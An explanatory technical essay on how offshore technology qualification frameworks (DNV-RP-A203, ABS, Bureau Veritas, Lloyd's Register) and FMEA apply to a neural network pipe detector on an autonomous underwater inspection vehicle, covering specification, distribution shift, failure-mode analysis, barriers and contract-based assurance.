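# Qualifying neural network components with engineering frameworks

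## What is technology qualification, and what does a learned component change?

Technology qualification is the structured gathering of evidence that a new technology will work reliably within stated limits. It is common in offshore oil and gas, where equipment may sit on the seabed for decades and repairs are expensive. Classification societies do much of this work. These companies write technical rules for ships and offshore structures and certify compliance with them. Lloyd's Register, one of these societies, defines qualification as providing evidence and arguments that a technology will function reliably in its target environment, "within specific limits and with an acceptable level of confidence".

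Engineers ordinarily show that a product is fit for use by following a standard, which condenses long experience with similar products. A new product has no such experience behind it. *New Technology Qualification* (2018), a leaflet from the American classification society ABS, says that industry codes often develop more slowly than technology, so existing rules may not apply directly to a new design. DNV GL's *Technology Qualification* (2013) is a recommended practice for technologies that fall outside existing, validated requirements and whose failure would put life, property, the environment or money at risk. Proven equipment may also need to be qualified again when its environment changes, as may proven components in a new arrangement.

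Technology qualification is a legal duty in Norway. Under *§ 9 Qualification and use of new technology and new methods*, a rule of the offshore safety regulator Havtil, companies must draw up criteria for developing, testing and using new technology, and the criteria must represent the real conditions of use. According to *Technology qualification*, DNV's description of its own service, DNV has applied its procedure to more than 120 technologies, from downhole safety valves to tidal energy systems.

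A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Such components fall into the same gap between technology and standards. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee, found that many current standards for safety-related systems do not directly address machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it. Qualification is therefore an obvious approach to try, but it is unclear whether it works for learned components, because engineers developed it for equipment such as valves and pipe connectors.

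### An underwater vehicle and its detector

Suppose an underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline without a pilot. A neural network, the detector, marks the pipe in sonar or camera images, and the vehicle steers by the marked position while it records the pipe's condition. If the detector misses the pipe, the vehicle can leave the route and the inspection fails, and if the detector marks the pipe in the wrong place, the vehicle can hit the pipe.

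*Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2024) describes an existing vehicle of this kind. It sweeps the seabed in rows with side-scan sonar, which builds an image from echoes on either side of the vehicle. When a neural network finds the pipe, the vehicle goes to the spot and starts tracking. If it loses the pipe, it goes back to searching and starts a timer. If the timer runs out, the vehicle heads for the pipe's last known position.

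Safety engineers divide a system like this into components. ABS's *Guide for Assessment of the Process for Product Reliability* (2022) defines a component as the lowest-level item whose failure modes and contribution to the whole can still be identified. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a component can fail to perform its function, such as reporting no pipe when one is in view. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case a vehicle moving towards a pipe that it has wrongly located. Risk combines the frequency of harm with its severity, and the National Academies committee counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. A safe system can therefore still carry some risk, and the tolerated level differs between, for example, a passenger aircraft and the same aircraft in military service.

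Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets its safety requirements, along with the work that produces that confidence. Engineers often present it as a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The operating envelope is the stated conditions in which operators may use the system. For the pipeline vehicle, it might cover depth, current, visibility and pipe diameter.

### How engineers train and test a neural network

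A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. To train a detector, people first label example images by drawing a box around the pipe in each one. An algorithm then repeatedly runs the network on these images, computes a "loss" that measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Given n labelled images xᵢ with labels uᵢ, training searches for parameters θ that make the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ; θ), uᵢ) small, where h is the network's output and ℓ is the loss on one image. Engineers then measure the error rate on labelled images that they kept out of training. This rate predicts performance at sea well only if the images at sea resemble the test images. A difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

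### Four assumptions

Classical qualification assumes that engineers can specify what the item must do and list its failure modes from known mechanisms. It also assumes that the item they test is the item they will use, and that the test results predict how it will perform in use. A steel valve on a subsea pipeline meets these assumptions fairly well, which makes it a useful comparison for the detector.

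### Specifying the function

A buyer can specify most of what matters about a valve. It must open and close on command at a given pressure and temperature, and leak no more than a given amount. *Risk Based Qualification of New Technology* (2020), guidance from the French classification society Bureau Veritas, calls for acceptance criteria with a clear pass or fail result, generally stated as numbers such as a maximum pressure or speed.

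Nobody knows how to turn a requirement like "mark the pipe" into a condition on pixels. The National Academies committee similarly asks how one would specify, for a vision model, that an image contains a car. Engineers supply examples instead, and the committee concludes that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible image. Engineers have to trust the network to interpolate between the examples, which some learning algorithms do badly.

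The examples can also be wrong. A missing or badly placed box amounts to a faulty requirement, and even careful labelling involves choices that no requirements document records. *SubPipe* (Álvarez-Tuñón, Ribeiro Marnet and colleagues, 2024) provides labelled camera and sonar data from the inspection of a real pipe partly covered by sand. Whoever labels such images has to decide whether the "pipe" includes the stretch under the sand, and a network trained on the labels will learn that decision.

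This weakens the assumption, but engineers can still specify what the vehicle as a whole must do, such as how close it may come to the pipe. They can also set a maximum error rate for each kind of condition. The committee also wants them to specify the amount of training data and the "dimensions of variability" it must show, which for a pipeline might include water clarity and depth of burial. But a maximum error rate limits only the average error over a set of images, whereas a valve buyer would not normally accept a valve that closes on only 97 percent of commands.

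### Listing the failure modes

Bureau Veritas gives a table of 32 typical failure modes, such as "fails to open", "internal leakage" and "physical binding or jamming", plus a catch-all entry. These failures result from physical and chemical mechanisms, such as corrosion and fatigue, that engineers have studied for a long time, so the list can come close to being complete. Completeness matters because the stated aim of DNV's recommended practice (DNV, 2019) is that the failure modes and the qualification activities are "relevant and complete".

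The detector's output can be wrong in only a few ways. It can miss a pipe, report one that is not there, or put a real one in the wrong place. The Bureau Veritas table has entries that fit, such as "loss of output". The causes are harder to anticipate. Corrosion makes a valve leak, and engineers know roughly when to expect corrosion. A detector may miss a pipe because of any image feature that training happened to link to the answer. The National Academies committee cites a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence for a bear. A pipeline detector could similarly come to depend on the ridge of sand beside a pipe, and then fail where the current has swept the sand away.

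Engineers cannot find such a dependence by looking inside the component, because the internals of large networks are so hard to interpret that the committee considers it impossible to inspect them for errors and gaps in coverage. Engineers can check indirectly by altering the background of an image or computing which regions of it drove the output, but these checks help most with shortcuts that somebody already suspects. In a well-known demonstration, a change too small for the eye to notice made the image network AlexNet label a school bus as an ostrich. Deliberate attacks may be a minor worry on the seabed, but the demonstration shows that human intuition, including about which images look alike, is a poor guide to where a network will fail.

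### Testing the item that goes into use

When engineers test a valve to destruction, they install a different valve from the same production line. Applying the test results to the installed valve depends on consistent manufacturing, so Bureau Veritas wants notice of changes to the manufacturing process and may require requalification (repeating some or all of the tests). Havtil likewise advises companies to keep using the methods, procedures and equipment they used in the qualification.

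Here the detector has an advantage over steel. Once engineers stop training it, they have a frozen model with a version number and fixed weights that are identical in every copy. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, considered only models that finish learning before they enter service. The specialists thought this a reasonable first step towards certification.

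The item being qualified includes more than the weights, however. Moving a model to the vehicle's own computer can change its floating-point arithmetic, a problem that Delseny and colleagues acknowledge but leave aside. A different sonar will produce different images. The vehicle also works in what the National Academies committee calls an open world, where it will meet things that were not in the training data, perhaps a fishing net draped over the pipe. The committee wants such systems to have an "outer loop" in which operators detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the model. Retraining can change the weights throughout the network, so a new version may do worse on images that the old one handled well. Because the earlier test results describe the old version, operators must choose between keeping the detector they tested and updating it for new conditions, unless they can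 requalify it each time.

### Carrying test results over to use

For Bureau Veritas, the basic principle of qualification is to simulate service conditions as realistically as possible. Tests can rarely last as long as the equipment will, so engineers speed up the ageing. They identify how the material degrades, raise the temperature or the load, and work out how much service life the shortened test represents. This extrapolation can be wrong, but known physics supports it.

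No comparable law relates a detector's score on one set of images to its score on another. Even on familiar data, a network falls short of the ideal function, and Delseny and colleagues give three reasons. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent that function, the training data are only a sample, and the algorithm may not find the best available parameters. Distribution shift can add further error.

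The National Academies committee traces distribution shift to three causes. First, training data may cover part of the operating envelope poorly, as when all the images come from clear water. Second, engineers may have trained on simulated images because real ones were scarce or dangerous to collect. Third, the mix of cases in operation may differ from the mix in training. Training tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, so a detector trained on only a few images of buried pipe will make more errors in a field where most of the pipe is buried.

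Tests on public pipeline data can have a narrow basis. *YOLO-Based Pipeline Monitoring in Challenging Visual Environments* (2025) reports an evaluation on part of the SubPipe dataset, which comes from a survey along a single 1 km pipeline in Porto. There were few alternatives, as Álvarez-Tuñón and colleagues believed that SubPipe was the first labelled underwater dataset from a real pipeline inspection. A high score on such data is good evidence about that pipe in that water, but weak evidence about a pipeline in the North Sea.

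More data would help, but deciding how much is enough is hard. Every image is far from every other when distance is measured in raw pixels, so "coverage" has no simple definition. The committee found that a learned component's validity depends on its training data varying in all the important ways that inputs will vary in use, and that nobody can check this before deployment.

### Two engineering cultures

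Some of the difficulty arises because machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures. The National Academies committee called this its most important finding, and saw minimal interaction between the two fields. As of the end of 2024, machine learning researchers mostly studied components in isolation, and did not generally write formal specifications or analyse failure modes. The committee contrasted the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, which it put at 97.0 percent, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that it took as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough because ImageNet accuracy is measured per image, while safety engineers often state failure rates per hour of operation, and one wrong label need not cause a failure. Still, better averaging over frames will not close a gap of seven orders of magnitude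 if the detector fails on every frame of the same buried stretch.

In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, an article about a webinar on the study, Frueh (2025) quotes two committee members on how machine learning and safety engineering differ in outlook. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, said that machine learning has generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level of safety, while machine learning aims for models that generalise to all environments. Qualification follows the safety engineers' approach, so it favours a detector for one type of pipe in one region over a detector for anything on the seabed, even if the second has the better average score.

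To close the gap, the committee wanted both learned components with verified accuracy throughout their operating envelope and a surrounding system that could tolerate their mistakes. That system would use additional sensors, fault detection and more cautious behaviour when the component reports high uncertainty. These safeguards have weaknesses too. A monitor that checks whether the vehicle is still inside its envelope may itself rely on a learned component, and will then make errors. The search routine in *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* is a simpler safeguard that responds sensibly when the pipe disappears from the detector's output, but a confident detection in the wrong place would not trigger it.

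## How does offshore qualification work, and where does a neural network strain it?

DNV-RP-A203 is DNV's recommended practice on technology qualification, and Havtil accepts it as a way to meet the Norwegian rule on new technology. It grew out of Demo 2000, a programme for Norwegian offshore technology. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, a Norwegian engineering magazine, suppliers were taking on more responsibility for quality as their work moved beyond the well-known standards. A supplier can follow the procedure alone, or hire DNV to manage the work or to confirm that the supplier followed it. The current edition dates from 2019 and was amended in 2021.

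*Additive manufacturing* (2017), a guideline on 3D-printed parts for ships from DNV GL (DNV's name from 2013 to 2021), sets out the procedure in six steps. Engineers write down what the technology must do, sort its parts by novelty, and look for ways it could fail. They then plan tests and analyses to address those failures, carry out the plan, and compare the results with the requirements. If the results fall short, they change the design or the requirements and repeat the affected steps.

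### Qualification basis

The qualification basis describes the technology, its functions, its intended use, its operating environment and the targets it must meet. Engineers judge everything that follows against these requirements. For the pipeline vehicle, they can fill in most of the basis. They can record the frozen model's version number and the sonar and computer it needs. They can also state the range of depths, currents and pipe diameters, the minimum distance to the pipe, and the share of the route the vehicle must record.

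Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) would help with the operating envelope, because it distinguishes normal, degraded, fall-back and contingency states. Slightly murky water might put the vehicle in a degraded state, in which it slows down but carries on. If the water became too murky to continue, the vehicle would enter the fall-back state and surface. However, the guidelines exclude machine learning systems that are components of larger systems, so they do not strictly cover a detector inside a vehicle.

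The detector's own function is harder to write down, since its specification is largely its training examples. The envelope may also be incomplete. Engineers limit a valve's pressure and temperature because they know these variables drive its failures. They can limit visibility and burial depth for the detector, but its errors may depend on something nobody thought to list, such as the texture of the sand. A vehicle could then stay within every listed limit and still receive images that the detector handles badly.

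### Technology assessment

Engineers next divide the technology into elements and give each one a class from 1 to 4. The class depends on how new the element is and on how much experience exists with its application, meaning the operating conditions, the environment or the purpose. DNV GL uses this matrix:

| Application | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
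| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited knowledge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Class 1 means no new technical uncertainties, class 2 new uncertainties, class 3 new challenges and class 4 demanding new challenges. Class 1 elements go through ordinary design and quality control, while those in classes 2 to 4 go on to the threat assessment. DNV GL put 3D-printed pressure equipment in at least class 3 or 4.

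The vehicle's thrusters and pressure housing would probably be class 1. The detector's class depends on whether engineers classify the network design or its particular set of weights. A standard design that many companies already use has some field history, and with limited knowledge of the application it falls in class 3. The weights have no field history, so they fall in class 4. DNV GL also recommends at least a simple assessment of the familiar parts, because a new element can affect them in unexpected ways. For example, an autopilot that worked well with a human pilot's steady commands may behave differently when the detected position jumps from one image to the next.

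The choice between class 3 and class 4 makes little difference at first, because both lead to a threat assessment. It matters later, when a supplier wants to call the detector proven. DNV GL reserves class 1 for technology whose operating margins engineers can document with proven tests, calculations and analyses. A valve that works at 300 bar and bursts at 900 bar has a clear margin. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of how far an image is from one that the detector would get wrong. The detector's own confidence score isn't reliable enough, because detectors can give wrong answers high scores.

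Years of service would not be conclusive evidence either. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a DNV report for Havtil, warn that software can work for years and still fail on a combination of inputs it has never received. Under DNV GL's scheme, a change to any element, including software, also means the technology no longer counts as "proven". A detector that engineers retrain every season might therefore never qualify as proven.

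### Threat assessment

For each element in classes 2 to 4, engineers list the failure modes, trace each one to its causes and mechanisms, and estimate its probability and consequences. They often do this with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet method. Teknisk Ukeblad reported DNV's view that nobody can plan a relevant qualification without first identifying the failure modes. Hans Axel Bratfos, then in charge of qualification at DNV, said that a team should in principle investigate all of them and use the risk ranking to pick out the important ones.

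A failure mechanism is useful because engineers can model it. Suppose seawater removes 0.1 mm of steel a year from a valve body that has 3 mm to spare. After 25 years the valve body will have lost 2.5 mm, leaving 0.5 mm to spare. If warmer water doubled the rate, the spare steel would run out after 15 years. Engineers can measure the corrosion rate in a laboratory and use the model to predict corrosion under conditions they did not test. DNV lists developing such models among the standard activities of a qualification.

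Engineers can start a similar list for the detector. Its failure modes are missing a pipe, reporting one that isn't there and putting one in the wrong place. For causes, engineers could draw on the threats listed by Markussen and colleagues, which include inadequate training, poor data, overfitting (learning irrelevant details of the training data) and gradual changes in operating conditions. But unlike corrosion, none of these gives engineers a way to predict failures. "Inadequate training" explains a missed pipe after the fact, but it can't be used to calculate how often the detector will miss pipes or to identify in advance which images will cause misses.

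Engineers can measure error rates under different conditions and combine them. If a share wₖ of the images comes from condition k, and the detector misses the pipe in a fraction mₖ of those, the overall miss rate is Σ wₖmₖ. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of exposed pipe and 20 percent of buried pipe. On a route that is 10 percent buried, it will miss 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 percent. On a route that is 60 percent buried, it will miss 12.4 percent. This method predicts how the miss rate changes with the mix of known conditions, but it can't predict the miss rate for a condition missing from the list or a burial depth that nobody tested.

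Ordinary software has much the same problem. Markussen and colleagues write that there is no agreed way to calculate the probability that software contains serious weaknesses, or that operation will produce the inputs that expose them. They also say that exhaustive testing is usually impossible, and conclude that failures caused by AI will often be a special case of failures caused by software. Part of the strain therefore comes from applying a hardware procedure to any complex program. Learning adds to it because engineers can't read a neural network's logic and check it against a written requirement, as they can with ordinary code.

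According to Markussen and colleagues (2024), DNV-RP-A203 is oriented towards physical components and has limited guidance on software-based functions, so they advise companies not to rely on it alone for AI. An earlier edition, *Qualification of New Technology* (2011), did include an appendix with a process for qualifying computer software. The gap extends beyond DNV. In *Software FMECA approach provides guidance for determining risks, probability of software failure*, Rossi (2016) noted that offshore standards refer to a close relative of FMEA but that there is little guidance on treating software in it.

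### Searching for failures

If engineers cannot derive the detector's failures from a mechanism, they can search for them. In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at DNV, tried this on BLIP and CLIP, two models that connect images with text. They assumed that a slight change to an image should not change the model's answer, so testers can find errors without labelling each altered image.

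The search could combine six changes to an image, including rotation by up to 5 degrees, zoom, shear and a small sideways shift. It looked for combinations that altered the image as little as possible and the output as much as possible. The size of an alteration was the sum of its changes, each divided by the largest one allowed, so a rotation of 3 degrees counted as 0.6. Yousaf and colleagues ran the search on 30 underwater images that BLIP had classified correctly, and compared it with random combinations of the same changes. They found that the guided search was significantly more effective overall and produced more severe failures even with minimal changes, but for BLIP, random search did better on several images.

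The results need careful interpretation because the robot's task was to identify rubbish, not pipelines. The researchers also counted any change in BLIP's object counts as a failure, although zooming in could push an object out of the picture and make the new count correct. For CLIP, the lowest threshold for a failure was a shift of only 1 percent in confidence.

Still, the method would suit the pipeline detector, because a vehicle in a current tilts and drifts. It would give engineers concrete entries for the threat assessment, such as "misses the pipe when the camera tilts 3 degrees in low contrast". It would not measure how often such failures happen at sea, and a search that found no failures would not prove that there are none. DNV seems to be at an early stage in this area. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026), from the same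 EU research project, describes DNV as lacking evidence on how to integrate such models reliably into underwater robots.

### Planning and running the tests

In the qualification plan, engineers describe the evidence they intend to produce and link each item to a claim about the technology and to the failure modes it addresses. They also set acceptance criteria and explain why they chose these qualification activities. For partly buried pipe, they might plan to test the detector on 2,000 images from five pipelines not used in training. The detector might pass if it misses the pipe in at most 3 percent of the images and never loses it for more than 20 metres at a time. The second condition matters because the vehicle can handle scattered misses more easily than one long gap.

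Engineers can write such a plan for every failure mode they have listed. The explanation is the weak part, because they have no model of the detector's errors that they can use to tell whether five pipelines are enough to represent the rest or the plan needs fifty.

The plan is in some ways easier to carry out for a frozen detector than for a valve. Engineers can run the detector on a million images without wearing it out. Markussen and colleagues warn that some AI systems are harder to qualify because they give different results when engineers repeat the same test. The frozen detector should largely avoid this problem, because the same image on the same computer should produce the same output. But the vehicle will never record exactly the same image twice, so repeatable results in the laboratory do not guarantee repeatable results at sea.

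Labelled images from real pipelines are scarce, so engineers also use simulators and water tanks. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), a study of an underwater inspection vehicle, used only simulators at the stage it reports. In simulation, engineers can vary currents and pipeline burial, but they then have to show that the simulated images resemble real ones closely enough for the detector to behave the same way.

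### Performance assessment and the loop back

In the last step, engineers compare the evidence with the qualification basis and the acceptance criteria. According to DNV GL, they can then approve the technology, redesign it or cancel its deployment. A certifying body may issue a technology certificate if the technology meets all its requirements. The detector can formally pass this step, since engineers can check its error rates against the criteria. But the criteria are based on a list of failure modes, so the result is unreliable if that list is incomplete or wrong.

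The detector differs most from the valve in how engineers fix and retest it after a failure. If a valve leaks because of a poor seal, engineers redesign the seal and repeat only the tests that the seal could affect, because they know that a new seal will not weaken the steel. If the detector misses buried pipe, engineers usually add images of buried pipe and retrain it, which can also change its behaviour on exposed pipe. They would then have to rerun all the tests, though much of that takes little effort once they have the images.

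If engineers add the images that exposed the fault to the training data, a good score on those images no longer shows that the detector can handle new ones. Each round of changes and retesting may therefore require new images from the sea. Even if engineers don't train on the test images, they will gradually fit the detector to that particular test if they keep adjusting it until it passes.

Sometimes changing the requirements is better than changing the network. Engineers could exclude routes with long buried sections from the operating envelope and leave those routes to a piloted vehicle. This fits the procedure well, since qualification applies only within stated limits. It works if the operator can tell beforehand which sections are buried, perhaps from an earlier survey, though currents may have moved the sand since then.

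### Planning for the detector to fail

Markussen and colleagues argue that a company cannot qualify an AI model as an independent module. The company has to start from the requirements for the whole system, and qualifying the model may force changes elsewhere in it. Norwegian offshore safety relies on barriers, which are measures that prevent an accident or limit its consequences. Engineers assume control functions will sometimes fail, so they add independent functions that can stop the process or keep it safe.

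This lets the vehicle's designers avoid some of the difficulty with failure mechanisms. They could fit an echo sounder, with its own electronics, that stops the vehicle when anything comes within two metres ahead. Its operation does not depend on why the detector went wrong. Engineers can model the echo sounder's failures in the usual way, and the argument that the vehicle will not collide then rests mainly on a simple device.

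The standards behind the Norwegian rules limit the safety that engineers can claim without such barriers. Markussen and colleagues explain that if a function controls a safety-critical process and was not built to a recognised safety integrity level (a grade of required reliability), engineers must assume it will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once every ten years. A barrier that relies on a human operator should count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. A vehicle without a pilot may lack even this barrier, because nobody is watching for detector errors.

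Barriers have limits here too. The echo sounder prevents a collision, but it does not inspect the 300 metres of pipe that the vehicle missed. It also helps only because this vehicle can stop safely, usually by floating to the surface. A drilling rig that holds its position with thrusters cannot simply switch them off. Markussen and colleagues expect the threshold for AI in inspection vehicles to be low because a collision would often do little damage. The pipeline vehicle is therefore a relatively favourable case, and success with it would not carry over easily to a learned component that controls a well.

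### The ABS and Lloyd's Register procedures

Other classification societies divide the work differently. ABS has five stages that follow a product's development: feasibility, concept verification, prototype validation, system integration and operation, so a supplier can show progress before the product is finished. Lloyd's Register has three stages: technology verification, technology validation and performance review. Technology validation includes the qualification plan and most of the tests, and the performance review includes test results from the field.

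For the detector, the strongest point of the ABS scheme is its separate integration stage, where engineers could find problems such as an autopilot that reacts badly to jumps in the detected position. Lloyd's Register's review of field results and training documents would show how the detector performs with real crews in real water. Under both schemes, the central difficulty is still deciding which tests would be enough.

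### What DNV added for machine learning

In October 2023 DNV launched nine new or updated recommended practices on AI and related digital technology. DNV-RP-0665 covers machine learning applications. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec describes it as a set of processes for assuring that an application is trustworthy throughout its life cycle. DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), is a framework for any system that contains or relies on AI components. Under this framework, the detector is an AI component and the whole vehicle is an AI-enabled system.

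DNV-RP-A203 starts from failure modes, while the newer framework starts from claims that matter to the people affected by a system. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a presentation by a DNV researcher, shows how engineers support a claim such as "the system is safe" with smaller claims, evidence, assumptions and a rationale. For the vehicle, the main claim might be that it will not hit the pipe. Supporting claims would be that the detector places the pipe within half a metre in the stated conditions and that the echo sounder stops the vehicle in time.

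This format is useful for learned components because someone has to write down why the test images represent the pipelines where the vehicle will work, and a reviewer can then challenge that assumption. But the format does not provide that reason, and a well-organized argument is still weak if it relies on images from five unrepresentative pipelines.

DNV also wants assurance to continue after deployment. At the launch, DNV (2023) said that its conventional certificates are normally valid for three to five years, and that each data point an AI-enabled system collects could invalidate such a certificate. This is plausible for a system that learns from every data point, but it overstates the problem for a frozen detector, whose weights don't change when it receives new images. Most new images won't show that the seabed has changed or that the certificate's assumptions were wrong, though some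 may.

In March, DNV (2026) announced a position paper with the same title as DNV-RP-0671. The paper recommends modelling the entire system, taking a modular approach to risk, linking claims to evidence, and continuing assurance as the system changes. Christian Agrell, DNV's programme director for AI assurance, said that trustworthy AI "does not require us to start from zero". On *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, the page that presents the paper, DNV adds that existing assurance methods will be effective only if companies combine them with the routines they use to deploy, monitor and update models.

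DNV has a commercial interest in these conclusions. It sells technology qualification and a two-day course on DNV-RP-0665, and continuous assurance would presumably bring in more work than issuing a certificate every few years. That does not make the advice wrong, and the National Academies committee, which does not sell certification, also wanted operators to keep looking for new conditions after deployment.

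### Modules and contracts

Several companies may build one vehicle without any of them understanding all of it. Under DNV's approach, each company produces an assurance module for its own part, and contracts connect the modules. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) explain how this works in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*. A contract K = ({A₁, …, Aₙ}, G) states that a component will provide the guarantee G as long as the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold.

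The detector's contract might guarantee the pipe's position to within half a metre, provided visibility is at least three metres and the sonar is working. The autopilot's contract might assume a position accurate to within one metre. Engineers then have to show both that each component satisfies its contract and that the detector's guarantee is strong enough for the autopilot's assumption. In this example the guarantee is strong enough, because a position accurate to within half a metre is also accurate to within one metre.

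If engineers retrain the detector and show that it still meets the same contract, the autopilot's module stays valid. McGeorge and Glomsrud expect this to keep changes contained and reduce repeated work. That could save a lot of work on a vehicle whose detector needs frequent updates.

The method helps less with the detector itself. McGeorge and Glomsrud say that contract-based design gives no insight into the arguments and evidence inside a module, which remain a matter for specialists. A learned component also fits awkwardly into the logic of contracts. If the detector is accurate to within half a metre in only 97 percent of images, its guarantee does not imply the autopilot's assumption. Engineers could rewrite the autopilot's contract to tolerate occasional errors, but they would then have to specify how many errors may occur in a row, which they cannot determine from the detector's average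 accuracy.

The nearest published case is an autonomous passenger ferry. In *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design*, Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024) applied a DNV framework built on the same ideas, though they do not present the work as a trial of DNV-RP-0671 or DNV-RP-0665. To study how the ferry avoids collisions while crossing on a fixed path, they first gave the whole ferry a contract to keep a safe minimum distance from obstacles, then worked down to the component that plans the ferry's motion. One of that component's assumptions is that it receives the position, speed, heading and size of every obstacle "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy".

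The case shows that engineers can turn a general safety goal into specific demands on components, but it is not a completed qualification. Glomsrud and colleagues omitted the steps for checking dependencies between components and left most of the other contracts for later iterations. They also did not settle how to use a contract to choose the simulated tests, judge the results and check the simulator. The closest equivalent to the pipeline detector is the ferry's situational awareness component, which would report obstacles. Its contract includes a guarantee of the required accuracy, but no figure for that accuracy and no evidence that the component achieves it. There still seems to be no published case that takes a learned component through either of DNV's 2023 practices from start to finish.

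## Can failure mode and effects analysis cover a neural network?

Teams often use FMEA, a worksheet method, for DNV's threat assessment, and the National Academies committee lists it among the basic tools of safety-critical design. A team that cannot complete the worksheet for a neural network will struggle to plan its tests.

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) applies FMEA to vehicle cameras in four stages. Engineers list the known or possible failure modes, establish the causes and effects of each, rank them by risk, and act on the worst. The method suits a camera because its parts, such as the lens and image sensor, break in familiar ways. NASA describes a version that applies the same method to software components. A neural network is harder to divide because its layers do not usually have separate functions that engineers could list and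 check.

### The worksheet and the risk priority number

Each row of the worksheet describes a failure mode, its cause, its effect and the controls against it. A team gives the row three ratings, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise. The detection rating is higher when the controls are less likely to catch the failure in time. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN) and deals with the rows with the highest RPNs first.

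A team might fill in three rows for the pipeline detector like this (the ratings are invented):

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pipe in view | Few training images of buried pipe | Part of the pipe goes uninspected | 5 | 7 | 4 | 140 |
| Reports a pipe that is not there | A cable resembles a pipe | Vehicle follows the cable and loses time | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
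| Marks the pipe in the wrong place | Unknown | Vehicle hits the pipe | 8 | 2 | 8 | 128 |

The missed pipe ranks first, although a collision would be worse. This order depends partly on how the team happened to number its scales. The ratings are ordinal, so they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A failure with an occurrence rating of 8 happens more often than one rated 4, but it may happen a hundred times as often rather than twice as often. Multiplying the ratings treats them as measured quantities. If the team had labelled the collision's severity 9 instead of 8, the severities would be in the same order, but the collision's RPN would be 144 and it would rank first.

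Very different risks can also have the same RPN. The 1,000 combinations of ratings produce only 120 different values, so a severe but rare failure can tie with a frequent nuisance. The FMEA handbook that the American and German car industry bodies published in 2019 replaced the RPN with a table that assigns each combination a high, medium or low priority. The table avoids the multiplication, but the team still has to choose the ratings.

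### Which ratings have a basis

The severity ratings have the firmest basis, because they depend mostly on the vehicle. Engineers can calculate what happens when a vehicle of known mass hits a pipe at a known speed. But the same error can have different effects. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that failing to see an object is hazardous when the object is close and harmless when it is far away. Similarly, a two-metre error in the pipe's position matters little when the vehicle is 30 metres away.

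The team could split the row by distance, or follow NASA's practice of rating each failure mode by its worst potential consequence. NASA's rule is simpler, but it would give almost every row a similar severity rating, because almost any wrong output from a detector that steers a vehicle could lead to a collision in some situation.

The occurrence rating of 7 for missed pipe has some basis, because engineers can measure the miss rate on test images of buried pipe and estimate how much of the route is buried. The rating of 2 in the third row has no such basis, because occurrence normally describes how often a cause arises, and the team has not identified a cause. The team could instead use the share of test images in which the detector misplaced the pipe, but that share applies only to images like those in the test. The team would also need enough images to support a claim that such errors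 are rare.

The detection rating of 4 for a missed pipe is also reasonable, since the vehicle starts searching when the pipe disappears from the detector's output. Engineers can test this routine by deliberately deleting detections. The third row has a rating of 8 because the autopilot cannot distinguish a confident detection in the wrong place from a correct one. A supplier might want to lower this rating to 3 after adding a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an image differs from the training data.

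The lower rating would be hard to justify. The National Academies committee explains that networks learn to represent only the aspects of an image they need for their training task. If every pipe in the training data had a smooth surface, the network may not represent surface texture at all, and the novelty detector might then raise no alarm for a pipe covered in mussels. Engineers can test the alarm on unfamiliar images they have collected, but the result predicts performance at sea only if those images are representative of future surprises, which nobody can check in advance.

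These gaps can change what the team does first. Raising the occurrence rating in the third row from 2 to 3 would raise the RPN from 128 to 192, the highest in the table. Lowering it to 1 would reduce the RPN to 64, barely above the cable's. The team has no evidence for choosing among these ratings.

### Listing the ways an output can be wrong

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by listing wrong outputs without specifying their causes. The 2019 handbook supports this because it defines failure modes in terms of a function. It lists seven: a function can be missing, partial, intermittent, unintended, late, degrading over time, or "exceeding", meaning above the acceptable limit.

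In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (2024), Campean, Yildirim and colleagues adapted the list for systems that contain AI. They separated outputs with a fixed set of values, such as a speed limit, from outputs on a continuous scale, such as a distance. An "exceeding" distance is too long, but they saw no use for an "exceeding" speed limit, because a wrong value from a fixed set is simply wrong. They also added "early function", partly because different teams might otherwise classify the same early output differently.

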